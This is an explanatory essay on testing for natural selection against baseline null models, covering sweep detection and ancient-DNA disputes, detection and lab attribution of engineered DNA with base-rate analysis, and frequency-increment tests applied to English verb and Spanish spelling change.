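The sweep model and the model without selection both fitted all three histories well, including one with no beneficial mutations and one in which a third of the fixed mutations were beneficial. In general, sweeps were easy to confuse with bottlenecks, and background selection with population growth. If two models predict the data about equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1, and a researcher who tries only one will not notice that the other fits as well.

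To estimate selection, researchers need to know the population's history, because bottlenecks and growth leave patterns in DNA that resemble those left by selection. But they usually have to estimate that history from the same DNA, and selection distorts the variation they use to infer past population sizes. Johri and colleagues describe this as a circular problem. Biologists know how DNA is copied, which gives them a null model in principle, but they seldom know the history they need to put into it.

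A common solution is to estimate the population's history from synonymous sites and then use that history to estimate selection on replacement sites. But background selection also affects synonymous sites, because they lie right next to replacement sites. In species with plenty of DNA far from any gene, variation there is a better guide to history. For other species, Johri and colleagues recommend estimating the history and the effects of harmful mutations together. Their own method for this allows only simple histories and does not yet handle migration.

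Researchers have also tried to avoid the problem by looking for a pattern that only selection could produce. Fay and Wu's H, for example, is designed to detect new variants that have become very common, as happens in a selective sweep, when a beneficial mutation carries nearby neutral variants along with it. Its first results seemed to show widespread positive selection in fruit flies. Przeworski then found that the statistic misses many sweeps, and that several histories without selection can produce the same pattern. Later researchers combined several signs of a sweep in a method called SweepFinder, but it also gave many false alarms under certain histories. A severe bottleneck can reproduce even a more elaborate sign of a sweep, the pattern of associations between variants on either side of the beneficial mutation.

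Another shortcut is to calculate a statistic across the whole genome and treat the most extreme 1% of regions as selected. This can produce false positives, because even a genome that has never been under selection has a most extreme 1%. It can also miss selected regions that fall outside that 1%.

### Selection that leaves little trace

A small advantage may change an allele's frequency by less than drift does. Selection on a trait such as height can be strong and still hard to find, because hundreds or thousands of variants affect the trait and each needs to shift only a little. Akbari and colleagues looked for selection in DNA from ancient people in Europe and the Near East. The variants with the strongest evidence of selection were no more likely than others to affect psychiatric traits. But when they added up small shifts across the genome, variants now associated with schizophrenia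 seemed to have become rarer. This pattern disappeared only after they removed 825 regions.

A sweep is also harder to detect if it begins from several copies of the useful allele, because the region then keeps more of its diversity, so researchers now test their methods on both kinds of sweep. *Understanding natural selection in Holocene Europe using multi-locus genotype identity scans*, for instance, includes simulations of sweeps that begin with 25 independent mutations.

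The trace of a sweep fades as new mutations and recombination restore variation. Soni and colleagues note that tests are not expected to detect a sweep more than about 4N generations old, where N is the size of the population, and that in practice they usually fail much sooner. Stronger selection doesn't always make a sweep easier to detect, because a very beneficial mutation becomes fixed quickly. By the time anyone takes a sample, its trace may have been fading for longer than that of a less beneficial mutation that arose at the same time.

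Mixing between populations can also hide old selection. *1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000 years of natural selection in Europe* compares candidates for selection found in ancient DNA with those from an earlier search of modern European genomes. The modern search had found seven of the candidates from historical times, but only one from the Bronze Age and none from the earliest period. Later migrations may have obscured the older signals.

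Finally, selection can change direction. Akbari and colleagues tracked a variant of the gene TYK2 that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis. The variant's frequency rose from almost nothing to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%. A test that looks for a steady trend over the whole period can miss such a variant, because the rise and fall partly cancel out.

### The baseline model

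As a remedy, Johri and colleagues propose a separate baseline model for each population. It includes the processes that must have been occurring whether or not any beneficial mutation spread, including drift, mutation, recombination, changes in population size and the removal of harmful mutations.

Researchers should first match the simulated genomes to the real ones in sample size, gaps and sequencing errors. They then set the mutation and recombination rates, preferably from direct measurements in families. The population's history and the effects of harmful mutations are the hardest to specify. Researchers rarely know any of these exactly, so they run the simulations over a range of plausible values and see how much the results change.

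Researchers then apply the test to simulated genomes in which no beneficial mutation ever arose, and count how often it reports one to get the false alarm rate. Next they add sweeps of different strengths and ages and count how many the test finds, which gives its sensitivity. The test might, for example, find only sweeps from rare mutations that had an advantage above 1% and became fixed within the last 0.1N generations, which is 1,000 generations in a population of 10,000. A negative result would then be informative only about sweeps of this kind. If even strong, recent sweeps look the same as the baseline, the data can't show whether a sweep occurred.

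A baseline model built on the wrong history can fit the data as well as one built on the right history. The method therefore works best when some of its inputs come from outside the data being tested.

### Aye-ayes and barn owls

Soni and colleagues followed these recommendations in a study of the aye-aye, an endangered nocturnal lemur from Madagascar. They sequenced five animals and used a population history inferred in earlier work from DNA outside the functional regions. That history includes a steep decline when people reached the island 3,000 to 5,000 years ago and another in recent decades. The researchers simulated each of 14 chromosomes 100 times under this history, ran SweepFinder2 on the results, and took the highest score from any simulation as their threshold. In the real genomes, 3,462 sites in or near 71 genes scored above the threshold. A similar search for balancing selection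 produced 60 candidate genes.

This is a strict threshold if the baseline is right, because another simulated genome would exceed the maximum of the first hundred only about 1% of the time. But the simulations that set the threshold used uniform rates of mutation and recombination and left out harmful mutations. The researchers included varying rates and harmful mutations only when they measured the test's sensitivity. By the standards of Johri and colleagues, the threshold came from an incomplete baseline, and some of the 71 genes may be false positives. The candidates for balancing selection have some independent support. Genes for smell were heavily over-represented among them, which makes sense in an animal that communicates by scent. No type of gene was significantly over-represented among the sweep candidates after correction for the number of types tested.

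Soni and colleagues also concluded that they could have detected sweeps only if they were strong and recent, and balancing selection only if it was ancient. Their list therefore can't show how much selection aye-ayes have experienced.

Barn owls in western Switzerland offer a more direct test, because biologists have followed them for more than 30 years. In that time, the birds have become redder and more heavily spotted. Cumer, Topaloudis and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic bases of short-term evolution in wild barn owls*, sequenced 3,102 of them and examined the main genomic regions that affect these traits. They simulated drift in a population of 400, consistent with local counts, and compared the simulated changes with the real ones.

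| Region | Simulated drift | Share of runs favouring selection |
|---|---|---|
| MC1R (red allele) | Could not explain the rise | 34% |
| CORIN (red allele) | Could explain the change | 14% |
| Z chromosome (spotted allele) | Could explain the fall | 3.5% |

The last column comes from a separate analysis, in which a statistical model could choose between drift alone and drift with selection.

The spotted allele on the Z chromosome shows why the baseline matters. It became significantly rarer over the years, even though the birds became more spotted. A population this small can drift that far by chance, so the trend alone doesn't establish selection against the allele. Selection may still have acted on it, since 30 years is a short time to detect a small advantage.

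The red MC1R allele rose more than drift could explain, even when the researchers tried different population sizes. Migration is an unlikely cause, because allele frequencies were similar in owls born in the area and those that had moved in. The estimated advantage was 5.4%, with a margin of error that excluded zero. Cumer and colleagues call the evidence compelling, which seems a little strong, because drift alone was the preferred explanation in about two-thirds of the combined model's runs. An estimate whose margin of error excludes zero doesn't rule out drift. CORIN's estimated advantage of 4% also met that standard, yet drift could explain its history, and the researchers called the result inconclusive.

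### The dispute over ancient DNA

Akbari, David Reich and their colleagues tested for selection on a much larger scale, using data from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, who lived over a span of 18,000 years, and 6,438 modern people. Migration is the main danger in such a record, because the arrival of newcomers with different allele frequencies can make thousands of alleles more or less common at once without any selection. So for each of 9.7 million variants, the researchers tested whether the date at which people lived helped to predict their alleles after the model accounted for how closely they were all related.

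Without this correction, variants associated with height showed a change over time with a P value of 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹, which would normally count as overwhelming evidence. With it, the P value was 0.21. The new analysis also did not confirm 20 of 38 regions that earlier studies had reported as selected, in most cases apparently because those studies had not fully allowed for population mixture.

The test produces a Z score, the number of standard errors by which a variant's estimated advantage differs from zero. Even after the correction, the median squared score was 4.75 times as large as it should be if no variants were selected. The null model may still have underestimated how much alleles change without selection, or selection may have affected so much of the genome that even a typical variant was not neutral.

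When scores across the genome are higher than expected, geneticists usually assume the excess is error and scale all the scores down until the median is correct. In the study by Akbari and colleagues, that would have raised the threshold for a discovery from the usual 5.45 to about 11.9. They argued that this would be a mistake, because most of the genome is linked to variants that show signs of selection. They set the threshold with outside evidence instead. Variants with higher scores were more likely to be associated with a trait in the UK Biobank, a large database of health and genetic information. This likelihood rose with the score up to 8.23, where it levelled off at about 5.2 times the usual rate. The researchers reasoned that if many variants above that score were false positives, the likelihood would have kept rising, because false positives would become rarer at higher scores.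 They therefore set the threshold at 8.23 and found 479 regions that passed it, each with an estimated probability of selection above 99%.

This is a clever way to avoid circularity, since the trait data come from living people and not from the history of the alleles, but it is indirect. Background selection accounts for part of the association with traits, and allowing for it reduced the figure from 5.2 to about 2.4, although the plateau stayed in the same place. In simulations, selection for beneficial variants produced the pattern, but background selection and population mixture did not. The 99% figure is therefore only as reliable as those simulations and the interpretation of the plateau.

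Sasha Gusev, a geneticist who was not involved, had doubts about the statistical methods and told The New York Times (2026) that the findings "still require a leap of faith". Graham Coop was more concerned about a longer list of weaker signals. Akbari and colleagues found 7,689 regions using a looser threshold, at which about half of the discoveries should be false, and inferred that at least 3,800 had been under selection. Coop thought many of these changes might have nothing to do with selection.

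The large numbers of selected alleles also seem to conflict with earlier evidence. If hundreds of alleles had long had advantages of 0.5% or more, human populations should differ completely at many sites, but they do so at very few. Akbari and colleagues reply that the direction and strength of selection must have changed over time. Their test assumes constant selection, but they expect this assumption to cause missed cases rather than false positives. They also estimate that sustained selection in one direction caused only about 2% of all changes in allele frequency. Drift, migration and other forces could therefore have caused most of the change, even if thousands of alleles were under selection.

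*Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026), a separate search, tested 7,244 ancient and modern people from five regions of the world and reported far fewer significant signals, 31. A shorter list was to be expected because the study used different methods and divided a smaller sample among more regions, so it doesn't show that most of the 479 are false.

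Iain Mathieson, one of its authors, told The New York Times that he found the 479 regions more convincing than the claims about traits such as smoking and schooling, which rest on adding up tiny shifts in many variants. A slight error in the correction for population mixture could bias all these shifts in the same direction and look like selection on the trait. Akbari and colleagues checked for this by repeating the schooling analysis with variant effects measured in East Asia, where the pattern of mixture is unrelated to Europe's, and the signal remained. This makes mixture a less likely explanation, but because there were no schools for most of the period, it doesn't show what selection was acting on.

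## How well can engineered genomes be told from natural ones?

Tests for selection rely on a theory of how DNA changes when no variant has an advantage, but there is no comparable theory of what genetic engineers do. An analyst checking whether a laboratory altered a genome may also have only that genome, with no population or earlier generations to compare it with. So the analyst looks for traces of engineers' tools and for DNA that seems out of place in its host. Both searches require knowing what engineers usually do and how varied natural DNA is, which population geneticists can mostly do without.

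*Ensemble Detection of DNA Engineering Signatures* (Adler, Bader and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two strategies. A signature-based detector looks for matches to a model of engineered DNA. Engineers reuse parts such as vectors, the molecules that carry new genes into a cell, so a piece of a common vector in a wild bacterium is suspicious. An anomaly-based detector flags whatever doesn't fit a model of the host's natural DNA.

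Anomaly-based detection is difficult because nobody has a full catalogue of natural DNA, which is vast and keeps changing. Bacteria also take up genes from other species naturally, which makes "foreign" DNA hard to define in microbes, as Sowa, Broothaerts and colleagues (2025) note in *Detection of microorganisms, obtained by new genomic techniques, in food and feed*. Signature-based detection avoids some of these problems because engineered sequences are far fewer and change more slowly. Adler and colleagues found it essential for realistic samples, but it can only detect the kinds of engineering it has examples of.

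Both strategies also need correctly labelled data. Public databases contain engineered sequences that nobody labelled as engineered, and a detector trained on these databases will treat such sequences as natural. According to Adler and colleagues, every team in the main US research programme on detection had this problem, and correcting it took experts weeks.

Some changes are too subtle for either strategy to detect. An edit can be identical to a mutation that might have happened anyway, and then no one can tell from the sequence alone which it was.

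### Why a score of 99% can mislead

Tay, Didi and colleagues (2024), in *Synsor*, trained a neural network to distinguish natural plasmids (small DNA molecules that many bacteria carry alongside their main genome) from engineered vectors. The network's only input is how often each short run of DNA letters occurs in a sequence. On sequences held out of training, it correctly identified 1,977 of 1,986 engineered vectors and 1,698 of 1,709 natural plasmids, an accuracy of 99.4%.

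Tay and colleagues then tested the network on yeast. They split each genome into the pieces their software could assemble, and the network flagged 16 of 517 pieces from natural yeast as engineered. This rate of 3.1% was about five times its false alarm rate on plasmids. All four natural datasets contained flagged pieces, so treating any flagged piece as a sign of an engineered organism would have misclassified all four. The median number of flagged pieces was 5 in the 15 datasets from engineered yeast and 4 in those from natural yeast. The researchers had to compare the flagged pieces with a public database to tell real detections from false ones, and this confirmed an engineered construct in 10 of the 15 engineered datasets.

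The network had probably learned to tell vectors from plasmids, which isn't quite the same as telling engineered DNA from natural DNA. Its false alarm rate was measured on one kind of natural sequence and did not hold for another. The tests for selection had a similar problem when researchers used the wrong population history.

### The FELIX programme

A harder trial came from Finding Engineering-Linked Indicators (FELIX), a program of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA's *FELIX* page dates the program to June 2018. IARPA set a target of detecting 90% of engineered organisms (sensitivity) and clearing 99% of natural ones (specificity).

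Berkeley Lab led the testing. With two partners, it produced nearly 200 harmless organisms, with changes that ranged from single letters of DNA to large insertions and deletions. The competing teams didn't know which samples were engineered. The natural controls had never been fully sequenced before, so no team could look them up. The testing had four rounds, each harder than the last, and teams that performed badly had to leave. By the end, the samples included mixtures of up to ten organisms, soil, and material from the guts of a cow and a mouse.

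The testers also added natural oddities, such as bacteria that had picked up genes from other species. A detector that treats every foreign gene as a sign of engineering would wrongly flag these. Other samples contained influenza viruses with genes from different strains. Influenza strains often swap genes in nature, but these strains had never circulated at the same time or on the same continent. Recognising such a hybrid as artificial requires knowledge of the strains' history as well as the biology of influenza.

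The computational models that reached the end of the programme found between 55% and 70% of the engineered samples. Berkeley Lab then combined them into an ensemble, which found about 72% with 99% specificity, meeting the target for false alarms. The 72% comes from cross-validation, in which researchers score a model on data they did not use to fit it. Berkeley Lab rightly describes this as a considerable improvement on earlier tools, though hardly any existed when the programme began.

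### How GUARDIAN reduced its false alarms

Adler and colleagues published detailed results for GUARDIAN, one of the systems developed under FELIX. GUARDIAN runs several programs, called modules, that look for engineering in different ways. Its final blinded test had 100 samples, 60 with inserted DNA and 40 without. The researchers compared three ways to turn the modules' findings into a verdict.

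| Rule for calling a sample engineered | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Any module raises an alarm | Not stated | 28% |
| Experts review the alarms | 65% | 80% |
| Two modules flag matching DNA | 62% | 95% |

Under the first rule, GUARDIAN would have wrongly flagged 29 of the 40 samples without an insert. Under the third, it wrongly flagged 2 and still found 37 of the 60 samples with an insert. The experts found 39 of the 60 but wrongly flagged 8 of the 40. Their review took five days, while the automatic comparison took less than two hours.

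Agreement helps because different methods tend to make different mistakes. If two modules each wrongly flag 20% of clean samples and their errors are independent, both will flag only 4% of them. GUARDIAN's rule is stricter because the two modules must also flag matching stretches of DNA. A real insertion is in one place, so modules that detect it should report the same location. The system discards any insertion that only one module can find, though this reduced detection very little in this test.

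Agreement among the modules can't remove an error they share. Adler and colleagues suspect that the two remaining false alarms came from strains that were rare in the training data and that naturally contain sequences engineers often put in vectors. Engineers took many of their tools from bacteria and viruses, so an organism related to the source of a tool can look engineered.

The test also counted only inserted DNA as engineering, because GUARDIAN distinguished insertions from natural variation most consistently. One of the two false alarms was a virus with a deletion, which the test did not count. Subtler changes remained difficult for most of the FELIX systems.

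### From a good detector to a believable alarm

In GUARDIAN's test, 37 of the 39 alarms were correct. But more than half of the samples contained an insertion, a far larger share than a monitoring programme would see. Suppose one sample in 1,000 is engineered and a programme screens 100,000. GUARDIAN would find about 62 of the 100 engineered samples. It would also flag 5% of the other 99,900, or 4,995 samples. Only 62 of its 5,057 alarms, about 1.2%, would be correct.

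The same calculation for the FELIX ensemble and for the programme's target gives the following.

| Detector | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Correct alarms if 1 in 100 is engineered | Correct alarms if 1 in 1,000 is engineered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARDIAN | 12 | 11% | 1.2% |
| FELIX ensemble | 72 | 42% | 6.7% |
| FELIX target | 90 | 48% | 8.3% |

Even a detector that fully met the target would be wrong in more than nine out of ten alarms at the lower base rate. Raising sensitivity from 72% to 90% makes little difference. If the ensemble instead kept its sensitivity and made a tenth as many false alarms, about 42% of its alarms would be correct.

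The 1.2% figure is very uncertain because it depends on only two false alarms in 40 samples. GUARDIAN's true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 17%, which would put the share of correct alarms anywhere from about 9% down to 0.4%. A test with a few dozen clean samples can't show that a false alarm rate is very low, which matters most when engineering is rare.

Results from real monitoring are consistent with this. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a US project that sequences sewage to look for dangerous pathogens, searches for chimeras, single fragments that seem to join DNA from different sources. *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025) reports that the project's system had processed 892 billion pairs of short DNA reads by July 2025 and flagged 413 groups of them for human review. Although this was only about one flag for every two billion pairs, most of the flags were false.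 In 43 cases the DNA was engineered but posed no danger to people, and most of these were contamination from other work in a partner's laboratory.

In another case, the Nucleic Acid Observatory detected an engineered cytomegalovirus sequence in sewage and traced it to vaccine development at one of the sites it monitors. The detection was correct, but public health officials would have had no reason to act on it. Detecting that a sequence is engineered doesn't show who made it or why, and harmless engineering is presumably far more common than the dangerous kind.

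As the amount of data grew, the project risked producing more flags than people could check. It is now called SecureBio Detection, and SecureBio (2026) reports that frontier AI models do the first review of flagged reads, which has cut the human workload by about 80%. The models follow written criteria and can search a database of known sequences. This is a sensible use of a second test because real cases are much more common among flagged reads than among all the reads the detector screened. How much it helps depends on how often the models dismiss a real case, which SecureBio does not report.

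### Which laboratory made it?

Once investigators know that a sequence is engineered, they may want to find out who designed it. Genetic engineers make many choices that have little effect on the result, such as which standard parts to use and how to arrange them. Laboratories develop habits in making these choices, and a program can learn to recognise them. *Identifying widespread and recurrent variants of genetic parts* reports that the first deep-learning model for this task identified the correct laboratory 48% of the time.

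In 2020 the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge invited the public to work on the problem. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) describes the results. The organisers used 81,833 plasmids that 3,751 laboratories had deposited in Addgene, a repository that supplies plasmids to researchers. They pooled the laboratories with fewer than ten plasmids into one category, which left 1,314 possible answers. They also kept plasmids derived from one another in the same part of the data, so that a program couldn't succeed just by matching a plasmid to a close copy in its training data.

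| | Right laboratory ranked first | Right laboratory in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier machine-learning model | About 70% | About 85% |
| Winning team | 81.9% | 94.9% |
| Four prizewinners combined | 83.1% | 95.1% |

These scores are impressive, since always guessing the largest category would have been right only 7.5% of the time. The results were weaker for ruling laboratories out, which investigators may also want to do. The combined model's list had to be 177 laboratories long to include the true source 99% of the time.

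The models' confidence was also unreliable. For three of the four prizewinners, the stated probability differed from the actual success rate by an average of about 23 percentage points. The contest rewarded only the ranking, so the teams had no incentive to get the probabilities right. But an investigator needs a likelihood ratio to combine the result with other evidence, and can't get one from a badly calibrated score.

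Attribution is an easier problem than detection, which is why a program can pick the right laboratory from more than a thousand candidates more reliably than GUARDIAN can tell whether a sequence was engineered. Every sequence in the contest was engineered, so the programs needed no model of natural DNA and could not mistake a natural organism for an engineered one. They also had labelled examples from every named laboratory and only had to pick the best match. If the true source is missing from the list, a program will still name the most similar laboratory unless it selects the pooled category.

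Real investigations lack these advantages. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) notes that investigators must first establish whether engineering occurred, and that a program can identify only the laboratories in its training data. Crook and colleagues call the Addgene contest a highly simplified form of the problem.

Detection is easier when the observer knows what mark to look for. In *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking*, Provatas, Galanopoulos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) used AI models to generate DNA that carried a hidden statistical mark. Their detector found the mark in all 3,088 marked sequences from each model, and they estimated with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate on ordinary sequences was at most 0.85%. *New genetic fingerprint approach enhances detection of gene-edited organisms*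 (2025) reports that researchers at Sciensano, a Belgian federal institute, could identify one line of gene-edited rice that had no deliberate mark, even when it made up a small part of a sample. They already knew that line's genetic fingerprint, so they did not have to decide whether an unfamiliar plant had been edited.

### The dispute over a pattern in SARS-CoV-2

In these two cases, the researchers knew the pattern before they examined the sample. In a dispute over the virus that causes COVID-19, people noticed the pattern in the data. In October 2022, Bruttel, Washburne and VanDongen argued in *Endonuclease fingerprint indicates a synthetic origin of SARS-CoV-2* that a laboratory had probably assembled the virus's genome. Their evidence was the position of the sites where two enzymes cut DNA. Laboratories use such enzymes to join pieces of DNA, and the sites in SARS-CoV-2 seemed unusually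 evenly spaced, as they might be if somebody had arranged them for convenience. Bruttel and colleagues compared the genome with those of natural coronaviruses and of synthetic ones that laboratories had reported making, and concluded that it looked more like the synthetic ones.

The form of this argument is sound, because it compares how often natural and engineered viruses would show the pattern, which is a likelihood ratio. The disagreement is mainly about how often natural viruses would show it.

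Bruttel and colleagues had reported a 0.07% probability, or about one in 1,400, that their measure of the pattern would arise by chance. Hensel (2025), in *On the distributions of restriction sites in human and pangolin sarbecoviruses*, found an error of about 60-fold in this figure and calculated 4.2%, or about one in 24. Even if every engineered virus had the pattern, it could favour engineering by a factor of at most 24, instead of 1,400. Hensel also tested the spacing of the sites directly, using a measure he considered more informative, and found it no more even than expected. The positions of the sites were unremarkable for a virus of this family.

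Critics also objected to the choice of enzymes. Many enzymes cut DNA, and if one looks at enough of them, some will probably show a striking pattern by chance. According to *Preprint*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, Washburne replied that the authors chose these two because their regular pattern stood out right away. That doesn't answer the objection, because a pattern chosen for being striking will naturally look improbable. A better defence is that laboratories had used the same kind of pattern in earlier synthetic coronaviruses, which gives a reason to examine it that doesn't depend on SARS-CoV-2.

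How much the choice matters depends on which probability is right. Suppose twenty independent patterns would have seemed equally suspicious. If each has a 0.07% chance of appearing in a natural virus, at least one will appear about 1.4% of the time, which would still be surprising. If each has a 4.2% chance, which is Hensel's figure, at least one will appear about 58% of the time, so a modest search would explain the result.

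The University of Würzburg, where Bruttel worked, also rejected the claim. Its response, published by Healthcare in Europe, concluded that the analyses did not provide sufficient evidence of a synthetic origin. Wu (2023) compared the sites across a wider range of coronaviruses and likewise found that they did not indicate a synthetic origin.

The critics have the better argument about the null model. If natural relatives of the virus often have similar patterns, the pattern is weak evidence of engineering, however useful it might have been to an engineer. But a pattern that is common in natural viruses doesn't rule out engineering either, and Wu relied on other evidence to argue that the virus came from animals.

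## Have selection tests worked outside genetics?

Words, like genes, spread by copying. Speakers pick them up from other speakers, so "snuck" can replace "sneaked" because people prefer it or because of luck in who heard which form. Linguists have tried geneticists' tests for selection on words. Researchers who study digital organisms, fossils and elections have borrowed less, mainly the idea of comparing a record with what would have happened if nothing had pushed events in a particular direction. In most of these cases nobody knows the true answer, so it is hard to say whether a test worked.

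### English verbs

*Detecting evolutionary forces in language change* (Newberry, Ahern and colleagues, 2017) applied the frequency increment test to three changes in English grammar. The test checks whether changes in a variant's frequency lean in one direction more than drift would allow. The null model was the Wright–Fisher model of random copying, with uses of a word in place of copies of a gene. Here, a large "population size" means that chance has little effect on how often people use each form, not that a literal population is large.

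Linguists had often taken an S-shaped curve, in which a new form spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, as a sign that something favoured the form. Newberry and colleagues showed that drift can produce the same curve when researchers group the data into a few periods.

Their main data came from American texts published between 1810 and 2009. They found 36 verbs with both a regular and an irregular past tense, used 704,081 times in all. The test gave a P value below 0.05 for six verbs. The irregular form was gaining in four of these ("lit", "woke", "snuck" and "dove"), and the regular form was gaining in the other two ("weaved" and "smelled"). The gains by irregular forms were a surprise, because the prevailing theory predicts that verbs become more regular over time.

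At a 5% threshold, 36 verbs changing by drift alone would produce about 1.8 false positives. So about two of the six positive results may be mistakes, and the test can't show which. But the P values for all 36 verbs were too unevenly spread to have come from drift alone, so selection probably affected some of them. Drift was enough to explain the changes in the other thirty verbs, including "burned" and "spilled", though Newberry and colleagues note that this does not show selection was absent.

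They also looked for a cause. "Dove" gained ground while "drove" was becoming more common, after the invention of the car, and "quit" replaced "quitted" as people used "hit" and "split" more often. For all eleven verbs whose irregular rhymes were becoming more common, the estimated selection favoured the irregular form. If the direction were random, all eleven would favour it only about once in 2,000 tries. This is good evidence that the estimates reflect something real, provided the researchers didn't try many other patterns first.

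The second change was the spread of "do", as when "You say not" became "You do not say". The test detected selection for "do" in negative statements (P = 0.005) and negative commands (P = 0.003), but not in affirmative questions (P = 0.18) or negative questions (P = 0.27). Newberry and colleagues suggest that "do" became common in questions by chance, and that speakers then favoured it elsewhere for consistency. The first part of this explanation is weak, because failing to rule out drift in questions is not evidence that drift was the cause. The third change was in how English speakers negate a verb, from "Ic ne secge" to "I ne seye not" and then to "I say not". The test detected selection at both stages.

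### Grouping the years

Most verbs don't occur often enough in a single year to give a reliable frequency, so researchers have to group the years. Newberry and colleagues made groups with roughly equal numbers of uses, and set the number of groups at the natural logarithm of the verb's total uses, rounded up. "Light" has 8,869 past-tense uses, which gives ten groups. The first covers 1810 to 1863 and the last only 1994 to 2009. Other rules would be equally reasonable, because words have no natural generations.

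In *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, Andres Karjus and colleagues repeated the analysis with 13 groupings. The number of verbs that passed the test hardly changed, and was usually between three and seven. But different verbs passed under different groupings, and none passed under all of them. "Sneak" passed under almost every grouping that put an equal number of uses in each group, but under none that put an equal number of years in each.

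*Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks* (Karsdorp, Manjavacas and colleagues, 2020) reproduced these results and counted the reversals. With groups of roughly equal numbers of uses, 26 of the 36 verbs switched between selection and drift as the number of groups changed. With groups of equal length, only five verbs kept the same verdict throughout. These counts somewhat overstate the problem, because Karsdorp and colleagues treated any P value below 0.2 as a sign of selection.

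The verb "burn" shows how grouping the same data differently can reverse a test's result. When the groups have equal numbers of uses, "burned" already accounts for 86% of the first group, which leaves little change to detect. When each group is a decade, the share of "burned" rises from 36% to 62% and then 82%, which looks much more like selection.

Grouping can also cause false alarms. Suppose a form becomes more common by luck midway through a group of years. That group's average will be higher than the previous group's, and the next group's will be higher still. One lucky rise therefore counts as two moves in the same direction, which the test treats as a sign of selection. Coarse grouping also makes strong selection even easier to miss. In simulations with ten groups, the test missed more than 90% of cases where a form had a 10% advantage.

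Some of the trouble came from the texts. "Telled" had a P value of 0.12, low enough for Newberry and colleagues to discuss it as a possible case of selection, but it occurs only four times after the third group. The test can't handle a frequency of zero, so the researchers had added a small correction to the counts. As a result, the apparent changes in "telled" mostly reflected how often people wrote "told". "Spilt" is now used mainly as an adjective, as in "spilt milk", so it is no longer an alternative to "spilled" in the way the test assumes. In the earliest group, 44% of the examples of "wet" were not past-tense verbs.

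Karjus and colleagues concluded that the broad finding still holds, since drift alone could explain most of the changes under most groupings. That is fair, but it doesn't show that drift caused most of the changes, because each series had only 6 to 13 points and a test with so little data will miss a lot of real selection. Karjus and colleagues also pointed out that there is no objective way to check such methods, because nobody has a record of what past speakers preferred.

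### Newer methods on the same verbs

Karsdorp and colleagues tried to solve the grouping problem with a neural network. Real word histories aren't labeled as drift or selection, so they trained the network on histories simulated with the Wright–Fisher model. Each simulation used a population of 1,000 and ran for 200 generations, and one form had an advantage in half of the histories. They also added noise and grouped each history into a random number of periods, so that the network would learn to ignore the grouping.

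On simulated drift without grouping, the network wrongly detected selection 6.4% of the time, slightly more than the frequency increment test's 5.2%. Averaged over many groupings, its error rate was lower than the test's, at 8.1% against 10.1%. The network also produced a result for every history, whereas about 12% of the ungrouped histories failed a check of the normal distribution that the increment test relies on.

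The network classified 24 of the 36 verbs the same way whichever equal span of years was used to group the data, compared with five for the increment test. This makes it more consistent but not necessarily more accurate, since a program that always output "drift" would be perfectly consistent. The network also attributed more verbs to selection, including "burn", "dream", "lean" and "learn", but nobody can check whether it was right.

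The network's classifications also depend on how closely the simulations resemble real language. The training simulations used only one population size, but Newberry and colleagues had estimated values from about 80 to 22,500 for these verbs. In a population of 1,000, the frequency of a form used half the time typically changes by 1.6 percentage points per generation through chance. In a population of 80, it changes by 5.6 points, so a swing that would be unusual in the training data can be ordinary for a rare verb. Training on equal numbers of drifting and selected histories also builds in a 50% base rate of selection, which may be far from the true rate.

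In *Reliable detection and quantification of selective forces in language change*, Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023) returned to an explicit statistical test, using Guerrero Montero and Blythe's approximation to the Wright–Fisher model. They calculated the probability of each verb's history with and without selection, estimating the population size separately for each verb. To get a P value, they simulated 1,000 histories under drift and counted how many favoured selection more strongly than the real history.

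Guerrero Montero and colleagues found clear signs of selection in ten verbs, even after allowing for the effect of grouping the data into periods of 10, 20 or 40 years. Only three of these, "light", "wake" and "smell", were among the original six. The ten also included "burn" and "spill", which Newberry and colleagues had given as examples of changes that drift could explain. The results for other verbs still varied with the grouping. Guerrero Montero and colleagues argue that this happens because some histories are ambiguous, not because the method is faulty.

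The three methods broadly agreed, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.68. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be, because all three used the same texts and assumed the same model of copying. If real speakers don't copy words in that way, all three could be wrong.

Comparing groups of verbs is more informative. Guerrero Montero and colleagues suspected that speakers avoid the repeated sound in forms such as "betted", so they compared 19 verbs ending in a "d" or "t" sound with 34 others, using a larger collection of books. Nine of the 19 showed clear selection towards the irregular form, compared with seven of the 34. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. False alarms should affect both groups about equally, so the comparison can be right even if some of the results for individual verbs are wrong.

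### Spanish spelling reforms

The Real Academia Española, which regulates standard Spanish, has repeatedly ordered spelling changes. Unlike changes in English verbs, these reforms were deliberate and have known dates. Guerrero Montero and colleagues tested whether their method could find those dates from word frequencies alone. Guerrero Montero later added a sixth set of words to the test in *Stochastic Evolutionary Modelling of Language Change and Applications to Historical Data* (2024).

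The null model here was constant selection rather than drift, so any preference for one spelling stayed the same throughout. In the alternative model, both the strength of selection and the population size could change at some date, and the method searched for the date that fitted best.

| Spelling change | Year of reform | Year detected |
|---|---|---|
| "ss" to "s" | 1763 | 1775 |
| "x" to "j" | 1815 | 1825 |
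| "y" to "i" | 1815 | 1825 |
| Accent added to some words ending in "n" | 1881 | 1890 |
| Accent removed from other words ending in "n" | 1881 | 1880 |
| Accent removed from one-vowel words | 1911 | 1920 |

The largest error was 12 years, which is a good result for data in five-year groups. Most of the detected dates are late because the method doesn't distinguish the beginning of a rapid decline from its end, and often detects the end first.

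But this was easier than finding an unknown intervention, because the researchers knew which words each reform affected and pooled them to make the signal clearer. Further searching turned up changes in 1805 and 1840 that match no documented reform. Without the academy's records, nobody could have told which dates marked a decree. Two of the old spellings, those with "x" and "y", were already in decline before the academy acted, so even a correctly dated reform may have followed an existing trend.

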